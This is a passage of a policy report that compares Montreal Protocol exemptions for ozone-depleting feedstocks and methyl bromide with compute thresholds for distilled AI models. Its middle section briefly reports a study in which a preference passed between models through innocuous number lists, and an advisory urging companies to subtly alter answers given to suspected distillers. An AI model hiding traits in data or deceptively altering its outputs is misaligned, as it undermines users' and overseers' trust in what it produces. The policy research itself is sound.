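These emissions were about 90,000 tonnes in 2024. They fall in every scenario because old equipment containing HCFCs gradually releases less. But in the business-as-usual scenario, the tonnage stops falling around 2045, when losses from growing feedstock production offset the decline elsewhere.

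The recovery dates are for the middle latitudes, not the Antarctic ozone hole. They mark when the combined amount of ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere returns to its 1980 level, a common benchmark for recovery. Ozone itself may recover on a different schedule. Winn mentions estimates as early as 2040.

The delay could be longer than seven years, because Reimann and colleagues assume that production of several feedstocks stops growing after 2034. If production of every feedstock instead continued until 2050 on its trend of the past decade, the delay would be well over ten years. For a similar reason, the range of recovery dates in their main projection extends only one year before 2073 but four years after it.

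Countries can no longer gain the full seven years by cutting losses to 0.5 per cent, unless feedstock use grows faster than the main projection assumes. The low scenario assumes that factories cut their losses immediately in 2024, and emissions since then have already added to the delay. Carbon tetrachloride is long-lived, so what escapes today will still be destroying ozone decades from now.

Cutting losses would also help the climate. In 2050, emissions would be lower in the low scenario than under business as usual by the equivalent of about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 0.8 per cent of the carbon dioxide people emitted in 2024.

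### Process agents, which have an emission limit

A process agent is a controlled chemical that helps a reaction without becoming part of the product. Chlorine manufacturers, for example, have used carbon tetrachloride to remove nitrogen trichloride, an explosive impurity. The carbon tetrachloride stays in the equipment, and the factory replaces any that is lost.

The feedstock deduction does not cover this use, because the process does not turn the carbon tetrachloride into another chemical. In 1998 the member countries agreed on separate terms for process agents in Decision X/14. They listed the permitted uses and limited how much individual developed countries could add and emit each year. A country that kept to those terms could leave its process agents out of its calculated level, much as it does with feedstock. The original limits allowed developed countries together to add 4,501 tonnes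 a year and emit about 221 tonnes. The members have revised the list and the limits several times since, including in 2019.

The emission limit makes this exemption much tighter than the one for feedstock. The 1998 limit allowed all developed countries together to emit 221 tonnes, about half of what escapes from 10,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride feedstock at the current estimated rate.

It can be hard to tell which exemption applies. Some factories add carbon tetrachloride when they heat ethylene dichloride to make vinyl chloride, the raw material for PVC. In UNEP's *Decision XXIV/6*, member countries confirmed that the processes their technology panel had evaluated were feedstock uses. They asked countries with other such factories for more information, so that the panel could decide whether each plant used the chemical as a process agent or as feedstock, which is exempt from the emission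 limit.

### Losses and diversion

The losses described so far are lawful. Under the 1992 decision, an insignificant quantity of escaped feedstock is not a controlled substance, and no treaty rule sets a threshold for what counts as significant. A factory could therefore lose 4 per cent of its feedstock every year without putting its country in breach.

Diversion occurs when someone obtains a chemical as feedstock and uses or sells it for a restricted purpose, such as cleaning metal with carbon tetrachloride. The chemical was not "entirely used as feedstock", so the country had no right to deduct it. If the country's limit is zero, diverting even a small amount breaks the treaty unless another exemption applies.

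The members require an importer to promise the exporter, before shipment, that it will use the chemical as feedstock, and they require the importing country to report the quantity. In Decision XXIV/6, they also encouraged countries to exchange information on how they label and monitor feedstock containers. These safeguards can help trace a missing shipment, but they don't prevent leaks from equipment.

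Arithmetic can also reveal diversion, though not small leaks. To make tetrafluoroethylene, the building block of non-stick plastic, a factory heats HCFC-22:

2 CHClF₂ → C₂F₄ + 2 HCl

1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 can yield at most 578 tonnes of tetrafluoroethylene. If a factory reports using 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 but produces only 400 tonnes of tetrafluoroethylene, that output accounts for about 692 tonnes of the feedstock. The factory may have wasted the other 308 tonnes or turned them into by-products, but an inspector would have good reason to ask whether it sold some as coolant. Typical conversion losses of 0.6 per cent would be only 6 tonnes, which could easily go unnoticed among ordinary errors in measuring the yield.

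Secret CFC production is harder to fit into either category. A company that turns carbon tetrachloride into CFC-11 really has used it as feedstock, so the deduction is correct. The breach is the unreported production of CFC-11. Without the deduction, the carbon tetrachloride would still have appeared in the country's total if its maker reported it.

### Should the deduction be narrower?

Andersen and colleagues argued for a narrower exemption in *Narrowing feedstock exemptions under the Montreal Protocol has multiple environmental benefits*, a 2021 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They wrote that experience had disproved the original belief that feedstock posed an insignificant threat, and that member countries could restrict the exemption through the treaty's existing adjustment procedure while keeping it for essential uses. They argued that making less feedstock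 would reduce accidental losses and unauthorised uses, and could reduce plastic pollution because much of the feedstock goes into plastics.

Susan Solomon, who also co-wrote the 2026 study, sees no reason to keep a damaging exemption when other industries have had to give up ozone-depleting chemicals completely. She also told Winn that chemical companies are usually willing to consider alternatives and have thousands of other chemicals to choose from. That is encouraging, but it does not show that a good substitute exists for each feedstock. The 2026 study projects emissions and does not compare the costs of alternatives.

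Fluorocarbon producers have an interest in keeping the exemption, and some of the evidence supports them. Carbon tetrachloride, the feedstock whose losses most delay the ozone layer's recovery, is also a raw material for coolants that replace HFCs. Restricting it could make those coolants scarcer or more expensive just as countries are trying to phase HFCs down. But the phase-out of methyl chloroform went faster than industry had predicted, so the members would need independent evidence on prices and substitutes.

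The scenarios provide a better argument against restricting use. Cutting losses to 0.5 per cent brings ozone recovery forward by seven years, and eliminating them brings it forward by eight. If factories can reach 0.5 per cent, most of the benefit is available without banning any product. They probably cannot do so everywhere, because distribution alone now loses that much. Factories that convert feedstock where they make it could avoid much of the distribution losses, but they would still have to cut production losses sharply.

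So far, the member countries have asked for lower losses rather than requiring them. In UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/5* (2024), they noted the "significant increases" in feedstock production, encouraged better practices and invited countries to submit information voluntarily. They set no limit on use or emissions. The EU and Switzerland submitted a proposal on feedstock in July 2025, but it was still under negotiation when that discussion ended.

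There is an intermediate option, which resembles the old proposal to credit only the reduction actually achieved. Countries could deduct the feedstock they convert but keep counting what escapes:

Production = amount made − amount destroyed − feedstock × (1 − loss rate)

With a default loss rate of 4.3 per cent, the country with 10,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride would have a calculated level of 473 ODP-weighted tonnes instead of zero. If its factories could prove that they lost only 1 per cent, the figure would fall to 110. Companies would have a reason to measure and reduce their losses, and countries could keep making the products they need.

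Developed countries' limit for carbon tetrachloride has been zero since 1996, so a factory losing even 0.5 per cent of its feedstock would put its country over the limit. The members would also have to agree on an allowance for feedstock losses and on how quickly it should shrink.

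## Counting what a model takes from a larger one: distillation and synthetic data

The closest AI counterpart to feedstock is the "teacher" in distillation, the large model whose outputs train a smaller "student". The EU's guidelines leave the teacher's training compute out of the student's total, just as the treaty leaves feedstock out of its count. How much this omission matters depends on what the student gets from the teacher.

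### Probabilities, answers and reasoning

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the form of distillation that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the student learns to match those probabilities by lowering this number:

Loss = −Σ pᵢ × ln qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for option i and qᵢ is the student's. If the teacher gives three options 70, 20 and 10 per cent and the student gives them 50, 30 and 20, the loss is 0.89. The loss is lowest, at 0.80, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only from which token came next in a text. The teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens were plausible.

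Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A small network made 146 errors on 10,000 test images after ordinary training, but 74 after learning from a larger network, which made 67. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its overall bias against "3", it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the larger network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

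Companies that sell access to closed models reveal few or none of these probabilities, so developers mostly use this method with their own models or open ones. Google's *Gemma 2* report (2024) compares two versions of a 2-billion-parameter model, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The version that learned from a 7-billion-parameter teacher averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, and the other averaged 60.3. The 6 × N × D formula gives the same training compute for both.

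Anyone who can use a teacher can collect its written answers instead. The student trains on only the token the teacher produced at each position, so each token carries less information. Students pick up style and format easily, but they learn a skill only as far as the answers demonstrate it.

Written answers can also carry traits that no reader would notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The effect disappeared when the two models were built on different base models, so it probably explains little of what one company's model picks up from a rival's.

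Since late 2024, developers have been especially interested in answers that include the teacher's reasoning. A student can learn a procedure from these answers, such as trying an approach, checking it and starting again, but most of the knowledge that the procedure needs has to come from the student's own pretraining.

### What the experiments found

DeepSeek's report on its R1 reasoning model (2025) describes fine-tuning six smaller open models on about 800,000 examples from R1's development, roughly three-quarters of which showed step-by-step reasoning. These smaller models had no reinforcement learning. For comparison, DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher model. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on its first attempt.

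| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

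The 32-billion-parameter student did far better than the model of the same size that learned from its own attempts, and distillation took little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, they came to 4 billion tokens in all. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so generating them would have taken about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training the student on them once would have taken about 7.7 × 10²⁰. The student's pretraining, on 18 trillion tokens, had taken about 3.5 × 10²⁴. Even with three passes of training, distillation would have added less than 0.1 per cent to the pretraining compute.

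*s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains from much less data. The researchers fine-tuned another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google Gemini model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 50 per cent, and to 56.7 per cent when they made it reason for longer. The Gemini model scored 60 per cent. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain from longer reasoning is two problems. Training on all 59,000 examples the researchers had collected took more than 50 times as many chip hours and raised the 50 per cent score by one problem.

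*LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with 817 examples. It argues that the base model already had the mathematical knowledge, and that the examples showed it how to use that knowledge at length. If so, most of the ability came from computation already counted in the student's total.

The teacher can also give its own probabilities for each token in an attempt written by the student, a method called on-policy distillation. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares this with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from written answers. The model initially scored 55 per cent on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 chip hours, while on-policy distillation, from the same starting point, raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800.

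These savings depend on already having a teacher. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between teacher and student. When the teacher already existed, or would teach many students, distillation beat ordinary training up to a level of compute that grew with the size of the student. When a developer had to train a teacher for a single student, training the student directly generally worked better. They also found that a stronger teacher sometimes produced a worse student.

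Pistillo and Villalobos describe a loophole in which a developer trains a large teacher model, never releases it, and sells a student model that stays below the compute threshold. This becomes attractive when the developer also wants the teacher for its own research or to teach a family of products. Otherwise, training the teacher would waste computation.

In early 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given capability by up to about ten times. They inferred this largely from the relative sizes of student and teacher models, in examples that all predate the reasoning models of 2025. But a student a tenth of its teacher's size gives a tenfold saving only if it trains on as many tokens and performs as well. In the one experiment they plot, the best students matched ordinary models with 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. The Qwen3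 result is close to tenfold, but it covers only the last stage of training.

### Where students fall short

Every student in DeepSeek's table scored below R1, and the smallest student's gap to R1 was widest outside mathematics. On MATH-500, an easier mathematics test, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 83.9 to R1's 97.3. It solved about a quarter as many programming problems as R1, and on graduate science it scored not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

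A student model can seem much closer to its teacher in ability than it is. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the students' outputs as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the students had learned ChatGPT's confident style without its accuracy, and on tasks that the training answers did not cover well, they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT.

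Erben and colleagues cite a model with only 125 million parameters that scored 63 per cent on a test of school mathematics after specialised fine-tuning. They add that such small models seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones. A compute rule should therefore rarely treat a student model as equal to its teacher, but a law concerned with one dangerous skill cannot assume that a small student model lacks that skill.

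A student model can surpass its teacher if it also learns from its own experience. Pistillo and Villalobos describe this in "kickstarting", where a teacher model helps an agent at the start of its reinforcement learning.

### The dispute over Chinese developers

In 2026, distillation became a dispute between governments. On 17 July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that came first in a ranking of models for web programming. Within a week, the US official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

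Moonshot had already denied rumours of this kind. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, said on 21 July that K3's improvement came from original design changes, not from distilling existing models, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. Huang credited, among other things, a new training method that got as much from 20 trillion tokens as older methods got from 40 trillion. The same article reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, a critic of K3's release, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the American claim.

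The most detailed accusation came in September from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. Their joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests, often through proxy services that hid who was asking, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. It recommends that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers.

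Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the other two models came out in August or later. DeepSeek kept updating V3 during 2025, which might explain why they are listed, but not how DeepSeek could have distilled them by mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download. The advisory says Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 but gives no amount.

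The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. Buying the data would have added little to that figure. Ten billion output tokens would have cost $150,000 to $750,000 at the $15 to $75 per million that Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1. The omission is large only if the "true cost" includes a share of what the American companies spent building the teacher models.

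China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports a similar denial from the Foreign Ministry and says that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately reply to questions. Three weeks later, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. The accusation does not necessarily contradict Ball, since a company can distil a rival's model without owing most of its own model's performance to distillation.

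DeepSeek gave a fuller answer in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company said that it had not deliberately added OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of pretraining, but that web pages in its data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its base model may have learned from them indirectly.

American developers also borrow from Chinese models. In July, Beijing made a counter-accusation, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on open Chinese models. In the EU, a company that starts from another model's parameters has to count the computation used to produce them, while a company that trains on the model's answers does not.

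In November, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In an early case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. By February 2026, researchers at the university and the delivery company Meituan were using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, to teach a smaller model to organise such work. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

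Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The experiments make it plausible that distillation greatly improves reasoning and coding skills, even with a small amount of data. They are not evidence that it replaced pretraining, since the student models that gained so much had already trained on trillions of tokens. Comparing K3 trained with and without Claude's answers would help a lot to settle the question, but only Moonshot could run that comparison.

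### Three ways to count the same student

Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It writes 1 trillion tokens, and a student with 30 billion parameters trains on them once:

Writing: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ FLOP

Training: 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP

A rule could ignore the teacher, count the data it wrote, or also make the student inherit some of the teacher's own training compute.

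| Rule | Student's total, in FLOP | Over the EU's 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the teacher | 1.8 × 10²³ | No |
| Count the generated data | 3.8 × 10²³ | No |
| Count the data and inherit a tenth of the teacher's training | 5.4 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Count the data and inherit a fifth | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Count the data and inherit all of it | 5.04 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The simplest rule is to ignore the teacher, but this leaves out more than half of the computation that went into this student. For a student with 3 billion parameters, it would leave out 92 per cent.

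Counting the operations used to generate the data closes that gap by including only computation done for the student. This requires knowing the teacher's size, which a customer of a closed model usually doesn't know. If the teacher had 1 trillion active parameters instead of 100 billion, the total would be 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A regulator could ask companies that sell access to publish their models' operations per token, or it could set a default value.

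Erben and colleagues would count a fixed teacher's inference when the teacher supplies probabilities, but not when it writes reusable text. This distinction is hard to defend for ordinary distillation because, like reusable text, a teacher's probabilities for a fixed set of documents do not depend on the student, and a developer can store and reuse them. The distinction fits on-policy distillation better, since the teacher scores what that particular student has just written.

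A bigger weakness is that the amount of generated data is a poor measure of its value. At 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, ten billion tokens from an American model would add 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to a Chinese student model's total, or 0.02 per cent of the EU threshold. The thousand examples in the s1 experiment would add far less. A rule that counted generated data in full would therefore have almost no effect on the practices at issue in 2026.

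Inheritance is meant to capture that value, but nobody has a sound way to choose the share. In the example the student crosses the EU threshold if it inherits more than about 19 per cent, so the result depends on the percentage chosen. Erben and colleagues doubt that even complete records would help. They describe how the Allen Institute for AI used answers from a pool of outside models, graded by GPT-4o, to improve its 405-billion-parameter Tülu model. The step took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. There is no established way to convert those three points into a share of GPT-4o's training compute.

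Full inheritance avoids choosing a percentage but counts the same work repeatedly. If ten students each learn from their own trillion tokens, the official totals for the teacher and students add up to 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although the developers performed only 5.4 × 10²⁵. This would make a national cap unworkable, but it does less harm under a threshold that applies to each model separately, because nobody adds the totals together.

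Over-inclusion is the more serious problem there. A company might train a 1-billion-parameter model to sort customer complaints, using 10 million tokens from the same teacher. Generating the tokens and training on them would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, yet the model would inherit 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and count as one of the most advanced in the world. A student with two such teachers would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP even if no developer had trained a model with that much compute. And because the web is full of AI-written text, nearly every new model would inherit some compute from models its developer never chose to use.

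A law could exclude accidental cases by counting a teacher model's compute toward its student's total only if generated text makes up, say, at least a tenth of the student's training data. But that would exempt the s1 model, whose thousand examples were a minute fraction of everything it had trained on, and include a model trained on a lot of dull machine-written text.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two other remedies: regulate any student whose teacher is over the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models. In the example, the first would cover the student in the EU because its teacher was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the second would not, because the student's 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP is still below the lowered threshold of 10²⁴.

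New York's 2025 text covered a student based on its teacher's status, but only if the student cost at least $5 million. At the chip speeds and rental prices used earlier for inference, generating the data and training the student would cost roughly $1 million to $2.5 million, so that rule would have missed this student too.

### A teacher is not used up

It is much easier to assign feedstock to products than to assign a teacher model's training compute to its students. If a factory turns 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 into plastic, nobody else can use them, and a regulator who assigned every tonne to one product would get the right total. A teacher model is unchanged after generating a trillion tokens, so developers can use it to train the next student equally well.

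Spreading the teacher's compute evenly over its lifetime output would avoid double counting. If the teacher generated 1,000 trillion tokens before its developer retired it, the student that used 1 trillion would be assigned a thousandth of the teacher's compute, or 5 × 10²² FLOP. But nobody could calculate that share until the teacher was retired, and each student's share would shrink as the company sold more access to the teacher.

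The difference also weakens the case for a deduction. The treaty subtracts feedstock because the factory destroys nearly all of it, whereas distillation leaves the teacher intact and adds a second capable model. On the other hand, a released teacher is usually subject to the threshold itself, while feedstock is not counted toward the limit at all.

Distillation is also harder to check than chemical production. An inspector can compare a factory's feedstock with its output, but no fixed ratio connects a teacher model's tokens to a student model's ability. Developers can also save the teacher's answers and train new students on them long after the teacher's owner has withdrawn the teacher.

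For these reasons, having a large teacher works better as a reason to test a student than as a reason to add the teacher's compute to the student's total. A law could count the generated data, require developers to name the models whose outputs they deliberately trained on, and require dangerous-capability tests whenever one of those teachers was over the threshold. These tests cost little at modest inference budgets. The developer of the complaint sorter would have no further duties once the tests showed no dangerous capabilities, but a small student with one dangerous skill would be subject to further requirements despite its low total. The rule would depend on developers naming their teachers, and a company that had collected its data through false accounts would have a strong reason not to.

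## Exempting named uses: methyl bromide in farming and quarantine

The Montreal Protocol exempts some uses of the pest-killing gas methyl bromide because of their purpose. Farmers who wanted to keep using it after the phase-out date needed their government to obtain permission every year, and the exempted amount fell from 16,050 tonnes in 2005 to 2.85 tonnes in 2025. But countries may use any amount to treat goods for quarantine or before shipment, and they still use about 8,000 tonnes a year for this.

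### Why farmers and exporters wanted to keep it

Growers put methyl bromide into the soil before planting, usually under plastic film, to kill insects, fungi, weeds and nematodes (microscopic worms that attack roots). Exporters and quarantine officers release it in containers and ship holds, or under tarpaulins. According to *Alternatives to Methyl Bromide*, a discussion paper from the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), the gas usually works within a day, penetrates deeply and is effective over a wide range of temperatures. Many living plants tolerate it. Most substitutes lack at least one of these properties, so a user may need several treatments instead of one.

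Methyl bromide is also very poisonous to people. It lasts only about eight months in the atmosphere, so the ozone layer benefits quickly when emissions fall.

The member countries put methyl bromide on the treaty's list in 1992. In 1995 they agreed that developed countries would end its use by 2010, and in 1997 they moved the date to 2005. Developing countries had until 2015. The Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, published with the later changes, show that both schedules contained the two exemptions. The 1995 text allowed members to permit "critical agricultural uses" after the end date. The 1997 text dropped the word "agricultural", which opened the exemption to flour mills and warehouses as well as farms.

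### A yearly application and an open exclusion

For a critical use, the starting point after the phase-out date is zero. A government that wants more must go through the same steps each year:

1. It nominates a specific use and a tonnage, such as 2.85 tonnes for strawberry nurseries on Prince Edward Island in Canada.
2. It shows that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and that no feasible alternative suits the crop and its circumstances. It must also show that it is minimising emissions, that existing stocks are insufficient and that someone is working on alternatives.
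3. A committee of TEAP, the treaty's technology panel, reviews the evidence and recommends the full amount, a smaller one or nothing.
4. The member countries decide at their annual meeting.
5. The government accounts for what it bought, used and kept in stock.

The committee does not judge the market disruption, which the rules leave to the nominating country.

Quarantine and pre-shipment use needs none of this. A country leaves the amount out of its calculated level, as it does with feedstock. But most feedstock is converted into other chemicals, while most of a fumigant ends up in the air. TEAP (2026) estimates that 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes a year escape from these uses.

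A quarantine treatment targets a pest that the importing country is trying to keep out or contain. A pre-shipment treatment targets common pests, such as grain beetles, and must be officially required and carried out within 21 days before export. Each country decides which of its uses qualify and reports the yearly total, but nobody reviews whether an alternative would have worked.

The table compares the two exemptions. The critical-use figures are approved amounts from TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), and the quarantine figures are the amounts countries reported using.

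| Year | Critical use, developed countries (tonnes) | Critical use, developing countries (tonnes) | Quarantine and pre-shipment (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | Not yet phased out | About 10,000 |
| 2010 | 3,867 | Not yet phased out | About 10,000 |
| 2015 | 412 | 333 | About 10,000 |
| 2021 | 34 | 36 | 10,395 |
| 2022 | 34 | 10 | 7,526 |
| 2023 | 34 | 19 | 7,968 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 0 | About 8,000 |
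| 2025 | 2.85 | 0 | No total yet |

In 2005, approved critical use was about 1.6 times quarantine use. By 2024, quarantine use was roughly 2,000 times approved critical use. Canada was the last country with a critical-use exemption. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* records Canada's commitment not to request one for 2026, and TEAP received no nominations that year.

The quarantine total is lower than it was for most of the past two decades, but part of the apparent fall in 2022 occurred because some countries had not yet reported. By 2019, some countries had together cut their use by about 3,500 tonnes, but increases elsewhere had offset these cuts in the total, according to the Ozone Secretariat (2019).

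### Import rules that require the gas

The Ozone Secretariat (2023) reported that seventeen countries account for about 94 per cent of quarantine and pre-shipment use of methyl bromide. In 2024, India used 1,706 tonnes and the United States about 1,600. Australia, Viet Nam and Pakistan are also large users. The main uses are treating logs, sawn timber, wooden packaging, grain and soil.

Many of these uses have alternatives. Exporters can strip the bark from logs or treat them with phosphine gas while the ship is at sea. Heat works for wooden packaging, and switching to it cut China's use of methyl bromide on packaging from about 300 tonnes a year in 2012–2014 to 2 tonnes in 2023. Fruit can be treated with cold or irradiation. Some substitutes have drawbacks. Sulfuryl fluoride, for example, warms the climate 4,480 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide.

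An exporter cannot stop using methyl bromide unless the importing country accepts the alternative. India's Plant Quarantine Order of 2003 makes methyl bromide the only accepted treatment for many imports, and TEAP thinks this explains why India's own use rose from 329 tonnes in 2015 to 2,104 in 2020. The order also raises use abroad. Uruguay used an average of about 25 tonnes a year until it began sending more logs to India, and it used 142 tonnes in 2022.

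The standard of proof for new treatments protects the old one too. Many importing countries want evidence that a quarantine treatment kills 99.997 per cent of the pest. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a researcher needs a number of insects n, all of which die, such that

0.99997ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n of about 100,000. That is a great deal of work for one pest on one product, and the company that pays for it may sell very little fumigant. TEAP points out that methyl bromide often falls short of the standard itself, but it was in use before anyone demanded the test.

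New Zealand cut its reported use of methyl bromide from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024, after its exporters turned to phosphine and debarking and its regulator tightened the rules on releasing methyl bromide. At the port of Tauranga, equipment now recaptures 98 per cent of the methyl bromide used on logs. But some of the national reduction is use that now counts towards India's total instead, because New Zealand negotiated for India to fumigate certain shipments on arrival.

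### The same nursery soil under two exemptions

The boundary between the exemptions matters most for nurseries. Fumigating soil before planting was normally a controlled use, and Canada had to justify every tonne of methyl bromide it used to grow strawberry plants for transplanting. The United States is the only country that classifies soil treatment for nursery crops as quarantine use. It used up to 1,476 tonnes this way in 2009, about 200 times the amount approved for Canada's strawberry nurseries that year. The American figure has since fallen, but TEAP has no accurate total. California alone reported 348 tonnes for soil treatment before planting in data that TEAP cited in 2024.

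The American position has a legal basis. Pests travel in the roots and soil of young plants, and states restrict the movement of plants that may carry them. A 2002 law requires the US agriculture department to decide, when a state or local authority asks, whether such a treatment should count as an official requirement. NAPPO adds that the United States has consistently interpreted the exemption this way, which weighs against the idea that American officials relabelled the use to escape the 2005 phase-out. Still, the same treatment of the same kind of crop needed yearly approval in one country and none in its neighbour.

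TEAP has a wider concern that users are diverting quarantine supplies to other purposes or classifying ordinary uses as quarantine. The evidence is suggestive:

- From 2016 to 2022, countries reported producing 3,620 tonnes more for quarantine and pre-shipment than they reported using. Some of this may be stock or reporting error.
- Recent surveys found methyl bromide in sectors that had neither a critical-use approval nor a quarantine exemption.
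- Argentina reported using 19.2 ODP-weighted tonnes in 2025, or 32 tonnes of gas, although its limit was zero. The Ozone Secretariat was still waiting for an explanation when it published the figure.
- Research cited by TEAP found 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year of unexplained emissions in China.

The Chinese emissions are the strongest sign of unreported use, since even the low estimate equals half of the quarantine use reported worldwide. The global concentration of methyl bromide in the air has hardly fallen since 2019, but this is weaker evidence, because it would be expected to level off once controlled uses had almost ended and quarantine use continued.

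Old stocks make diversion harder to detect. Countries do not have to report stocks they held before their phase-out date, and TEAP believes about 1,000 tonnes may remain.

### What made critical use shrink

Most of the reduction came from governments requesting less, rather than from expert reviewers refusing requests. Requests fell partly because governments had to make their case again each year. For 2005, developed countries asked for 18,704 tonnes and the members approved 16,050, a cut of 14 per cent. Over the next six years, requests fell by 84 per cent, to 2,928 tonnes.

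Each exemption ended unless it was renewed, so a grower who wanted to keep using the gas had to gather evidence and persuade officials. Growers who had found a substitute had no reason to apply. The burden of proof was on the applicant, so gaps in the evidence counted against continued use. The members called these exemptions "limited, temporary derogations" in 2004 and required each applicant to submit a plan for ending its critical uses.

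Public records helped expose weak nominations. The Secretariat had to post a summary of each nomination within ten days, including why alternatives would not work, and it kept a public database of alternatives. A government would struggle to claim that a substitute would not work for tomatoes if a neighbour with a similar climate had reported using it.

Yearly reviews did not always reduce the approved amount. Australia's stayed at about 29 or 30 tonnes from 2015 to 2023, and Canada's was 5.261 tonnes for six years in a row. Canada had difficulty switching partly because the provincial government would not allow the main substitutes, which it feared would contaminate groundwater.

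Users also changed their methods more slowly than the approvals suggest. American companies held almost 13,000 tonnes in stock at the end of 2004 and about 10,000 a year later, so some users could use old supplies. In developing countries, money from the treaty's fund helped replace 91.5 per cent of controlled use before the 2015 deadline, when the first critical-use exemptions there began.

The procedure explains only part of the difference, because farmers could often change their methods without asking a foreign government, while exporters needed one to agree. Still, the procedure gave governments a reason to look for alternatives, and the quarantine exemption gives them very little reason to do so. India, for example, could keep a rule requiring methyl bromide without ever having to defend it to the other members.

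### The defence of the quarantine exemption

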